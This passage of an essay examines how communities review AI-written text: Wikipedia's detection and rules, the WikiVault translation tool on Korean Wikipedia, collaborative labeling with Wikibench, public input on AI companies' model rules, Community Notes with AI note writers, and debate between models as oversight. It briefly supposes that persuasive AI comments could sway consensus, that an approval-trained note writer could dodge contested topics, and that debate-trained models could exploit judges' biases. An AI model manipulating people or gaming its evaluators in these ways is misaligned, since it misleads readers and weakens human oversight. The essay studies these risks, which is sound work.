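A detector with 78% accuracy could wrongly flag many articles that people wrote. Suppose a model wrote 50 of 1,000 new articles, and the detector is right about 78% of each kind. It would catch 39 of the 50, but it would also flag 209 of the 950 that people wrote, so about five out of six flags would be false. The test used fairly small models from around 2024 and left out the commercial detector Pangram, which the nonprofit Wiki Education found highly accurate on Wikipedia text. Even so, the English guideline sensibly tells reviewers not to act on writing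 style alone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot.

Editors who use models openly also have to do a lot of checking, and some are much better at it than others. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 people who had used models for their edits. Experienced editors took on a wider range of work, knew how to bring the output into line with Wikipedia's rules, and generally got a good reception. Newcomers relied on models to make up for what they didn't know, but lacked the skills to judge the output, and other editors often rejected their work. They also missed the small, easy tasks through which people used to learn those skills. The sample is too small to show how common these patterns are, but the mechanism is plausible, since a model can help someone submit an article they aren't able to judge.

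### AI-written comments on talk pages

People can also have a chatbot write their side of an argument. English Wikipedia prohibits this in talk-page discussions, as LiAnna Davis of Wiki Education notes in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Its talk page guidelines let editors strike out or collapse obviously AI-generated comments, and let whoever closes a discussion discount them.

The rule exists partly because an editor can use a chatbot to answer every comment in a thread at length until opponents give up, and closers were already scarce before chatbots existed.

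Another reason is that the comments may be too persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Wikipedia's closers judge consensus by weighing arguments, so one fake account with an excellent argument could change the outcome even if the closer followed the rules perfectly.

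Talk pages have some protection that those experiments may have lacked. Opponents can reply, and an argument that misrepresents a book fails if somebody checks the book. The risk is probably greatest on obscure pages, where nobody will reply or check. TomWikiAssist's complaint also shows that a model can cite policy fluently without succeeding. But that account had already identified itself as a machine, and editors might have taken the same complaint more seriously from an account they thought was human.

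The prohibition can cause editors to dismiss valid corrections. Someone who writes poor English may have found a real error and asked a chatbot to explain it. If Ben collapses the comment without reading it, the error stays in the article. He can avoid this by checking any source the comment cites, but that again takes his time.

### WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but, by one editor's estimate, only about 2.5% as many active contributors. Korean-language sources are scarce on many subjects, so translating English articles is one of the main ways the Korean edition grows. General translation tools tend to break the links, citations and templates in these articles.

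WikiVault is a tool that uses a language model to translate English Wikipedia articles into Korean. A Korean Wikipedia editor developed it, and Wikimedia Korea, a local nonprofit, funded and tested it. The user picks an article, or part of one, and the tool produces a Korean version with the links, citations and templates converted automatically. The user then compares the two side by side, corrects the translation and publishes it. WikiVault can also draft an article from web sources, but translation made up about 99% of its use.

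Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, followed WikiVault from May 2025 to February 2026 and interviewed ten of its users. One of the researchers belongs to Wikimedia Korea, and one interviewee later joined the research team but did not analyze their own interview. The paper describes several precautions. Editors had to find WikiVault in their settings and switch it on, which its creators intended as a hurdle. Users saw a notice that they must review every translation. Each edit was automatically tagged in the article's public history so that anyone could find it, although users could technically avoid the tag.

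The creators didn't announce the tool until people could try it, because they expected an "exhausting and unproductive" argument about AI in general. Wikipedia's rules allowed them to wait. The delay let editors argue about actual translations, but it also meant opponents had no say until the tool was already in use.

It helped that the tool came from inside the community. The Wikimedia Foundation had a worse experience with an AI tool for labeling pictures on Wikimedia Commons, the image library that all the editions share. The tool suggested labels using Google's general-purpose image recognition and saved only those that a person confirmed. Human approval evidently wasn't enough to make people want the tool, which met a mixed reception and was out of use by September 2023, according to Yu and McDonald (2026), in *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons*.

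Few people used WikiVault, but they added a great deal of text in just under ten months:

| | Korean Wikipedia in total | With WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits to articles | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Text added, in millions of bytes | 813.7 | 220.0 | 27.0% |

By these figures, the average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, compared with about 400 for the average edit without it. Nearly 80% of these editors had made more than 1,000 edits before they first used the tool. One newcomer, whose mentor had shown him WikiVault, said he might have dropped out without it. So a model can help a beginner, at least when an experienced person is there to teach him.

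### The reviewers fall behind

WikiVault produced about 25 new articles a day. If a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing them all would take about 12.5 hours a day. The users were supposed to review the articles themselves before publishing, but their standards varied widely. One compared each translation with the English original and with Google Translate's version. Another usually published immediately and put the article on a list to check later.

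The backlog grew, and one administrator counted 3,366 articles still in the category for unreviewed translations, though people may have made some of these without WikiVault. The tags let editors see how much of the problem came from WikiVault. They created a separate category for its unreviewed articles and formed a team to work through them, but the backlog persisted.

One of the tool's supporters feared that somebody would propose banning AI altogether, and suggested instead limiting daily translations and letting administrators withdraw the tool from people who abused it. The developers could have added these restrictions on their own, but they left the decision to a public discussion. On February 23, 2026, the community introduced a daily limit for each user.

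Song and colleagues matched 4,360 articles that people had created with WikiVault to 4,360 others from the same weeks and on the same broad topics. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and still 65% longer 12 weeks later. In the week of creation, they were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have something removed, but a week later the difference was only two points. They were also slightly less likely that second week to receive any edit from a person.

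Most of the text survived, and editors made few extra corrections to these articles after the first week. The translations may have been good, or nobody may have checked them. The study didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell which.

### English judgments in Korean articles

A translated article also keeps the original editors' choices of content and wording. One administrator thought English Wikipedia editors would accept a sourced description of an athlete as "one of the world's best", while Korean editors would consider it a breach of neutrality. He also had to correct Central Asian names that the English articles had taken from Russian spellings. Another editor said English articles often omit background that Korean readers need.

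Users generally accepted what they were given because many of the cited books were hard to get in Korea, and they assumed that the English editors had checked them. The administrator noticed that some people had begun to treat the English edition's style as correct.

This is a weakness in the review as well as in the articles. Suppose the English article on the United Nations contains Anna's sentence with "but". A Korean reviewer who compares the translation with the original will find the translation accurate and approve it. If Ben later removes the sentence from the English article, it will remain in the Korean one. To check for slant, someone would have to consult the sources or ask whether Korean editors would have written the sentence themselves.

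Some editors worried that Korean Wikipedia would become a copy of the English one. The community held an event for writing about local subjects, and one contributor traveled to two historic towns to collect photographs and material. One administrator thought that editors now expected the best articles to contain something found in no other edition. The amount of text added to articles with no English counterpart stayed roughly stable, so WikiVault doesn't seem to have displaced that work so far, but with 55 users it may have been too small to.

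### A ban compared with a tag and a cap

The English and Korean rules are more alike than they look, because nearly all of WikiVault's use was translation, which the English ban also permits for people who can check it. The editions differ more in how other editors find out that a model was used, and in what editors do when there is too much text to review.

Editors of the English edition mostly have to infer AI use from the text. The ban discourages people from disclosing it, since admitting it can lead to deletion or a block, and the most honest users are the easiest to catch. WikiVault users had little reason to hide their AI use, and the tags on their edits let the community measure the backlog before deciding what to do about it. But the tag covers only that tool, so if someone pastes text from another chatbot into Korean Wikipedia, reviewers there have to guess too.

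The ban works better than a daily cap when the writer is a stranger. It lets a reviewer reject clearly machine-written text without checking every claim, which matters when the writer may never return to answer questions. It also discards some sound work, but an edition with more than 30,000 active editors can absorb that loss more easily than a small one. A daily cap suits a few dozen known editors. It would do little against an operator who ran 50 agents under 50 accounts, just as the three-revert rule does little against a group of friends who split the reverts among themselves.

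A cap for each person also doesn't limit the total. If 20 people may each publish five translations a day, reviewers could face 100 a day, and each new user could add five more. To stop a backlog from growing, the community would have to base the total on how much reviewers can check, then divide it among the users.

Nobody yet knows how well either approach works. The data on WikiVault end on the day the limit began, and the English edition has no reliable count of the AI text its editors fail to catch. But the Korean figures show that 55 well-meaning, mostly expert users could produce more text than a community's reviewers could check, even though each user had agreed to check their own work.

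A company that runs an AI encyclopedia knows its model wrote every article, so it doesn't have to detect machine-written text, but it still has to find reviewers. Reading Grokipedia's 6 million articles once, at half an hour each, would take 3 million hours, or about 1,500 people working full-time for a year. A company could hire that many reviewers, publish fewer articles, or mark the ones that nobody has checked.

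## Using public discussion to set labels and rules for models

A talk-page discussion that takes ten people an hour is far too slow for a single chatbot answer, and nobody could hold one for each of Grokipedia's 6 million articles. Such a discussion is much more worthwhile if it produces a rule or a set of labels that affects everything a model writes. Wikipedia's editors have tried this with the labels behind their anti-vandalism software. AI companies have asked the public about their models' rules, but the best-known exercises used surveys or votes, in which participants couldn't reply to each other.

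### ORES, whose scores editors could question

ORES was a service that the Wikimedia Foundation ran for Wikipedia's editors. It estimated the probability that each new edit was damaging, so that patrollers, the volunteers who check recent changes, could look at the most suspicious edits first. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, describe a setting that let patrollers skip 88% of edits and still see about three-quarters of the damaging ones.

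Editors could look up any ORES score and test what had influenced it by rescoring the same edit with one detail changed. In one example, ORES gave an edit a 93.9% chance of being harmless if its author had an account, and 91.2% if the author was anonymous.

Editors could also get the software changed. When ORES came to Italian Wikipedia, an editor set up a page for reporting mistakes, and within hours people had sorted the false alarms by theme. One group involved the word "ha", which means "has" in Italian but which ORES treated as laughter, a common sign of vandalism. The developers removed it from the Italian list of vandalism signs. On Basque Wikipedia, a volunteer thought that a model for grading articles gave too much weight to category links, so the developers removed that signal. The model's test score fell slightly, but editors reported that its grades matched their judgment better.

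The labels were harder to question. Many came from Wikilabels, a separate website where a single editor labeled each edit. If Ben labeled Anna's sentence about the United Nations as damaging, she would have no chance to reply, and people using the model wouldn't know that anyone disagreed.

### How Wikibench works

Wikibench lets editors label edits together. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wikibench*, built it for testing anti-vandalism models, and it works much like an article with a talk page. Suppose that Carla and Dev both come across Anna's edit:

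1. Carla is checking recent changes and opens the edit. A panel on the page lets her label it as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. She can say that she isn't confident, and she can add a note. She chooses "not damaging" and "good faith".
2. Because Carla is the first, her labels also become the edit's primary labels, which are meant to show the consensus.
3. Dev labels the same edit "damaging", because no source supports what the "but" implies. Once he has submitted this, a message says that he disagrees with the primary label and encourages him to discuss it.
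4. A public page shows the edit with everyone's labels and notes, and it has a talk page where Carla and Dev can argue.
5. Anyone can change the primary label, and anyone else can change it back. People who have already labeled the edit get a notice.
6. Only Carla can change her own label. If the primary label becomes "damaging" and she still disagrees, the dataset records that.

Editors can sort the whole collection to find edits with few labels or a lot of disagreement. The disagreement score takes confidence into account, so two unsure editors who disagree produce half the score of two confident ones. This helps separate ambiguous edits from those on which editors truly disagree.

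The usual way to handle disagreement is to collect labels privately and take the majority or an average. This loses anything that only one person noticed. In the Wikibench study, one participant saw nothing wrong with an edit that added a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee. A participant from Singapore had left a note saying that the picture showed a company logo and therefore broke copyright, and the first participant changed their mind after reading it. If five people had voted privately and only one had recognized the logo, the wrong label would have won four to one.

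Private votes prevent people from following the crowd. One participant worried that on Wikibench the "small guys" would follow the "big guys". People might also defer to the first label, as they may do with first votes in deletion debates. The panel reduced this problem by collecting a person's label before reporting any disagreement, but people could also label edits from the public page, where the other labels were already visible. A better version might hide the other labels from each person until they had submitted their own.

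### A week with 12 editors

Twelve editors of English Wikipedia used Wikibench for a week. They agreed to submit at least ten labels and take part in three discussions a day for five days, and each could receive $150. They labeled 757 edits, so they were paid at most about $2.40 per edit. Everyone exceeded the minimum, and half submitted more than three times the required number of labels.

Two or more people labeled only 57% of the edits, though the share was 79% for edits added while all 12 editors were active. For the remaining 43%, the "consensus" was one person's opinion, as it had been on Wikilabels.

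The participants' most useful contribution may have been a better definition of a damaging edit. The researchers had defined it as an edit that caused damage, which didn't help the group judge an edit that added more links to an article that already had too many. One editor thought the extra links made the text harder to read, while another thought they did no real harm. After discussing it, the group wrote a new rule under which people compare the article before and after the edit, and label the edit "not damaging" if it makes the article neither better nor worse. People labeling alone would probably have kept using different definitions without knowing it.

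They also removed edits that administrators had since hidden, so that the public could inspect the whole dataset. They added a warning that the dataset wasn't a representative sample of Wikipedia's edits.

To check the quality of the labels, the researchers had participants use Wikibench to relabel 90 edits that already had labels from Wikilabels. The two sets of labels differed on 33 edits. Five other editors, who didn't know either label, then discussed those 33 on an ordinary wiki page and chose their own labels, which tended to match the ones from Wikibench.

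This small test suggests that separate groups of editors reach similar labels when they can talk to each other. It can't show that Wikibench's labels were right, but where there are no known correct answers, such agreement is about the most we can ask for. On the other 57 edits, a single editor working alone had already reached the same labels as Wikibench, so a community short of time could discuss only the disputed edits.

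### Why the choice of labels matters

The labels used to test models can change which one scores best. The Wikimedia Foundation developed a newer model, Revert-Risk, to replace ORES. Its developers trained it to predict whether other editors would revert an edit, and it beat ORES in almost all of their tests, which also used reverts as the correct answers.

Using Wikibench's labels, Kuo and colleagues found that ORES was better than Revert-Risk at telling damaging edits from harmless ones. Given a random edit of each kind, ORES would score the damaging one as more suspicious 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk. In one case, Revert-Risk flagged an edit that removed vandalism as likely to be reverted. The vandal did revert it, so the prediction was correct, but a patroller who trusted the flag might have helped the vandal.

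ORES had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had trained it on editors' judgments of damage, which Wikibench also collected. Aaron Halfaker, who led the work on ORES, was also one of the Wikibench researchers. Still, the vandalism example shows a problem with treating reverts as labels, because people revert good edits for many reasons.

### Is a written policy enough?

Collecting labels takes work, and giving a model a community's written rules to follow would be much easier. Wikipedia's neutrality policy is a good test of this approach because editors have documented it in great detail and still argue about how to apply it.

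Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, first tested whether models could recognize biased wording. They used GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, which date from around 2023 and early 2024. Of the 300 passages in the test, Wikipedia's editors had flagged half as biased and rewritten the other half to be neutral. The instructions to the models sometimes included the policy and sometimes added ten examples of editors' decisions.

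No combination of model and instructions got more than about 64% right, and guessing would have got 50%. Including the policy made no significant difference. The models made different mistakes with the same instructions. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many passages biased and Mistral-Medium called too few. GPT-4's errors were balanced between the two, but a single strong word could mislead it. For example, it objected to a passage that only reported that an advertisement had called President Obama a hypocrite.

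GPT-4 was better at rewriting passages that an editor had already identified as biased. Across 800 rewrites, it removed 79% of the words that editors had removed. But only 37% of the words it removed were ones that editors had also removed. The researchers tried asking it to criticize the passage before rewriting it, and telling it to change only what was necessary:

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | GPT-4's removals that editors also made |
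|---|---|---|
| Criticize first, then rewrite | 89% | 29% |
| Criticize first, change only what is necessary | 82% | 36% |
| Rewrite directly | 77% | 37% |
| Rewrite directly, change only what is necessary | 67% | 47% |

Telling GPT-4 to limit its edits made it more precise, but it missed more of the bias. On average it changed about 14 words per passage, not counting very common ones, while editors changed about four. Editors mostly deleted words, but GPT-4 added more than it deleted. In a sentence about a language spoken on Java, the editor dealt only with the word "unfortunately", while GPT-4 also reworded other parts. Someone would have to check each extra change.

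The researchers asked 147 Americans, recruited online, to compare GPT-4's rewrites with the editors' versions without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. None of the raters were recruited as Wikipedia editors, and smoother grammar may have made the rewrites seem fairer. But sometimes GPT-4 arguably followed the policy better. One article stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions. An editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger claim, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one of its versions.

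Current models are far more capable, so the 64% is a poor guide to how well one would do today. Some of the difficulty also came from the test itself, because each correct answer was one editor's decision and the models saw the passage without the rest of the article. On Wikibench, participants disagreed with more than a third of the single-editor labels they rechecked, although those labels were about damage and intent, not neutrality. Even a model that understood the policy perfectly would fail to match some decisions made by a single editor. A written policy also leaves some cases open, which people settle by arguing about examples.

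### Asking the public about a model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Anthropic already trained its models on a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. In the exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed more than 1,000 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

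Polis doesn't let people reply to each other, so a participant who disliked a statement could vote against it or propose a different one, but couldn't ask its author what it meant. The organizers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, selected those that had support across different groups of voters, and turned them into principles.

Researchers trained a model on the public's principles and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias in a standard test and did about as well at language and math. Anthropic didn't adopt the public's principles as a whole, but in 2024 it added one of them, about respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

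The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. That August, *Collective alignment* reported the results of a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom were in the United States.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices, but they didn't discuss the Spec or have to read it. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

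The 80% agreement is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, and a different model might have ranked the answers differently. GPT-5 Thinking may also have agreed with the participants partly because it had been trained on human preference data. Like the earlier neutrality tests, this exercise suggests that written rules don't settle every case.

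OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model looked for patterns and suggested new wording, and a researcher did the same by reading the responses. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to respond to indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. It didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

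### The October 2026 Model Spec

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and act with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has more guidance on context and oversight. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it drops most of the rules on style.

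OpenAI is open about who sets the rules for its models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Other developers and users give the models instructions within those boundaries.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company made the spec public partly so that outsiders could criticize it, and that it is investing in methods such as collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the October changes and finds the new version similar in substance to the old one. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

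That is a serious weakness in a document based on broad values, because two models could accept both "human agency" and "harm minimization" but disagree about which matters more in a particular conversation. Something like Wikibench could supply better examples. The edits its users disagreed about most confidently, with their arguments and the label they settled on, are the kind of hard cases Mowshowitz wants. But OpenAI has no obligation to act on the criticism or even reply to it.

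### Should the developer judge the outcome?

In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI wrote the rules under discussion, chose the prompts, generated the answers, measured the agreement, drafted the changes and decided which ones to accept. Unlike the uninvolved editor who closes a Wikipedia discussion, it also had a stake in the result, since its internal review considered the public's preferences alongside product changes already under way. If an editor did all this in a request for comment, the losing side would get the closure overturned.

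OpenAI gives good reasons for keeping the final decision. Participants gave their preferences on specific prompts, and a rule that looks harmless in a single conversation might allow political manipulation on a massive scale. They also couldn't know whether a model would reliably follow a proposed rule, for example if it depended on guessing a user's intentions, and they weren't asked to weigh one principle against another. A company that has to run the model, and that people will blame if it causes harm, can't simply promise to do whatever 1,000 people prefer.

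These are reasons for a veto, but they don't justify letting the company decide what the public said. The Wikimedia Foundation can overrule Wikipedia's editors, but it doesn't write the closing statements for their discussions. An AI company could separate the two jobs in the same way. Someone independent would record what the participants agreed on and where they remained divided. The company would then publish its decision and explain any departure from their conclusions, so the public would know if it had rejected a popular proposal.

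OpenAI has done part of this by publishing lists of the proposals it adopted and rejected, and by releasing the participants' responses so that other researchers could analyze them. It also acknowledged that a largely automated process might not have enough legitimacy.

An independent closer would help less if the participants still couldn't talk to each other. The closer would have about 1,000 statements to read, with no replies to show which arguments withstood criticism. People who never heard about the risk of mass manipulation could hardly have considered it, so OpenAI's case for overruling them is partly a result of how it designed the survey. In an open discussion, its staff could have raised the risk as participants, and others could have challenged them.

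OpenAI says that turning preferences into rules takes hundreds of thousands of rankings, far more than any group could discuss, so discussion couldn't replace the whole survey. But OpenAI could pick out the few dozen prompts on which the public and the Spec disagreed most, and invite people from each side to discuss those. Participants would first give their own answers privately, so that they were less likely to follow the crowd, and then argue about the wording of a rule. Software could test that wording on the remaining prompts, and the participants could check whether the results matched their intent. If they thought the closer had misread them, they would need a way to appeal, perhaps to an outside panel like those that already review platforms' decisions.

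## Ratings across political camps and debates between models

Discussion is too slow for most of what models write, and it works only if opponents take part. Two techniques might provide opposing views faster. One collects quick ratings from people who usually disagree and publishes a text only if both sides approve of it. The other has two models argue against each other in front of a judge.

### How Community Notes scores a note

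Community Notes is a feature of the social network X that adds context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the feature in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An early version approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, so a group of like-minded people could get a note published by all rating it helpful.

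Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which they developed at Twitter. It predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The terms are:

- *μ*, the baseline: how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ, the rater term: how generous this rater is compared with others.
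- *i*ₙ, the note term: how helpful people find this note after allowing for their generosity and viewpoints.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Opposing camps have opposite signs, so the product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they aren't.

The program infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, giving similar values to those who like the same notes. It isn't given anyone's politics, but in practice negative values correspond closely to the political left and positive values to the right.

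X uses only the note term to decide whether to publish a note. If the term is 0.40 or higher, everyone sees the note under the post. If it is −0.08 or lower, the note counts as not helpful. Notes with values in between need more ratings.

The program finds the terms by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of the baseline and of each rater and note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty on viewpoints is five times lower, the program explains a rating by viewpoint where it can.

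Suppose that only one camp has rated a note, and all its raters found the note helpful. Let the baseline be 0.2, the rater terms 0 and the raters' viewpoints 1. The note's two terms must then add up to the remaining 0.8, and the split with the lowest penalty is about 0.67 for the note's viewpoint term and 0.13 for the note term. The note therefore falls well short of 0.40 when only one side has praised it, even unanimously.

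### A popular note that loses

Suppose a post on X repeats Anna's sentence about the United Nations and its 160 wars, and two people propose notes. Note A calls the post a smear and links to an article defending the UN. Note B explains how historians counted the wars and says they disagree about what the number shows. The same 100 people rate both notes, 80 from a camp with a viewpoint of 1 and 20 from a camp with a viewpoint of −1.

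| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings, larger camp | 76 of 80 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Helpful ratings, smaller camp | 1 of 20 (5%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Helpful ratings, everyone | 77% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note term, *i*ₙ | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Published |

Note A would win a vote. To calculate its note term, we again set the baseline at 0.20 and the rater terms at 0, and ignore the penalties, which matter little with this many ratings. The formula has to predict 0.95 for one camp and 0.05 for the other. The midpoint is 0.50, and subtracting the baseline leaves a note term of 0.30. The viewpoints account for the 0.45 difference between the midpoint and each camp's rating. Both camps rate note B at 0.70, so its note term is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If another 1,000 people from the larger camp rated note A the same way, its note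 term would still be about 0.30.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by showing misleading posts to Twitter users, some with notes and some without. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The team used that survey to choose among several methods, so 41% is probably an overestimate. In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, although the team had slightly lowered the threshold for including notes.

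The formula measures agreement between camps, not whether a note is true. In the earlier example of the dam, nine of the 13 people wanted the article to blame it for the flood. If people with that view came from both political camps, a note blaming the dam could pass easily, and a rater who had read the public inquiry would add only one "unhelpful" rating.

The formula also accounts for only one kind of opposition. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X represents each viewpoint with a single number to avoid drawing too much from limited data. But people may divide quite differently over a border dispute between India and Pakistan than over American taxes. A note that favors one country could win support from left and right even if nearly everyone from the other country objects.

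### Slow verdicts and notes nobody sees

Most notes never reach the public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that X had displayed 10.0% of 437,396 notes, and that 30.2% of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Some notes fail because the ratings come from one side. Many others, including good ones, get too few ratings for a verdict. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health never got past "needs more ratings".

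*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note, and an average of 65.7 hours because some notes take much longer. That is slow for a social network, where a false post can spread widely in an afternoon. It would be fast enough for an encyclopedia article, and it is much faster than a request for comment. Ratings of this kind can't check a chatbot's private answer, because only one person sees it.

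### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let approved AI programs write notes alongside people, but only people rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement. In an early count, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to the news site Indicator.

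In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the feature for X, report that X's own program wrote 52% of the notes published in June 2026. The program uses two versions of Grok, one of which the team trained on what raters had found helpful. It monitors ratings as they arrive and can delete a note that is doing badly after as few as three ratings. It can also submit a revised version after one or three hours if the first hasn't succeeded. The number of notes published each day has grown by 86% since X first admitted AI writers.

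In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, independent researchers Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. Left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. The AI notes therefore did less to bridge the camps than the overall result suggests.

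X nevertheless published a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%). X's rules made the program wait until enough users had flagged a post, so people usually submitted their notes first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, seems to contradict this. It found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. But it compared all the notes on X, including those people wrote on posts that hardly anyone saw. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, all of which had already attracted attention. That probably explains why the human notes did twice as well in their study.

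When raters called an AI note unhelpful, about half said that the post didn't need one. Some notes had corrected jokes. It would be more worrying if a program trained to win approval avoided the subjects on which the camps disagree most, as it might. X's program skips posts that it predicts won't get a published note, which saves the volunteers' time but could have this effect. The R Street Institute found that X published 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones. Those rates are encouraging, but they don't include the posts that the programs skipped.

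Human attention is still scarce. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that volunteers and programs submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. This implies that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). Models can write more notes if someone pays for the computing, but they haven't brought in many more people to rate them.

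### What a rating leaves out

Community Notes requires a text to have some support from its likely opponents, which is one of the best features of adversarial editing. Note B succeeded because most of the smaller camp could tolerate it. The larger camp couldn't outvote them, and the process didn't require a month of argument.

But a note's writer didn't have to answer objections either. Six people in the smaller camp rejected note B, and one of them may have known that its figure was out of date. That person could tick a box for poor sources and still get no reply. Taha Yasseri has criticized Community Notes for limiting direct discussion and suggests that X learn from talk pages.

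Raters also can't rewrite the text. If Ben objects to a single word in note B, he can rate the whole note as unhelpful or write a rival note, which then needs its own ratings. X has been trying out collaborative notes, which a model drafts and then revises several times in response to people's feedback. These give Ben a way to get the word changed, although the model still decides how, and the post underneath stays the same. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines how well collaborative notes do.

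### The argument for debate

Debate between models is meant to produce objections without waiting for a person to raise them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

The argument assumes that people can often recognize a mistake when somebody points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. It also assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep the whole story consistent while an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If both assumptions are true, developers could produce honest models by training them to win debates.

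Judges have biases, and a model trained to win debates could learn to exploit them. A judge may choose a false answer over a true one because it fits what the judge already believes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from early debate experiments. In 2022, short debates failed to help judges answer questions about passages they couldn't read in full. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 had more success when the debaters could see and quote from a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

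### Two tests on claims that people get wrong

More recent tests have used judges who start with strong or mistaken beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed whether claims about the disease were true, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued for and against the claim over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy advised the judge and argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

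Carro and colleagues ran a larger study with 507 people. The questions covered 10 scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each question offered one true and one false statement. About half the judges started with a false belief about the subject in general. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

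| Study | Help the judges got | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

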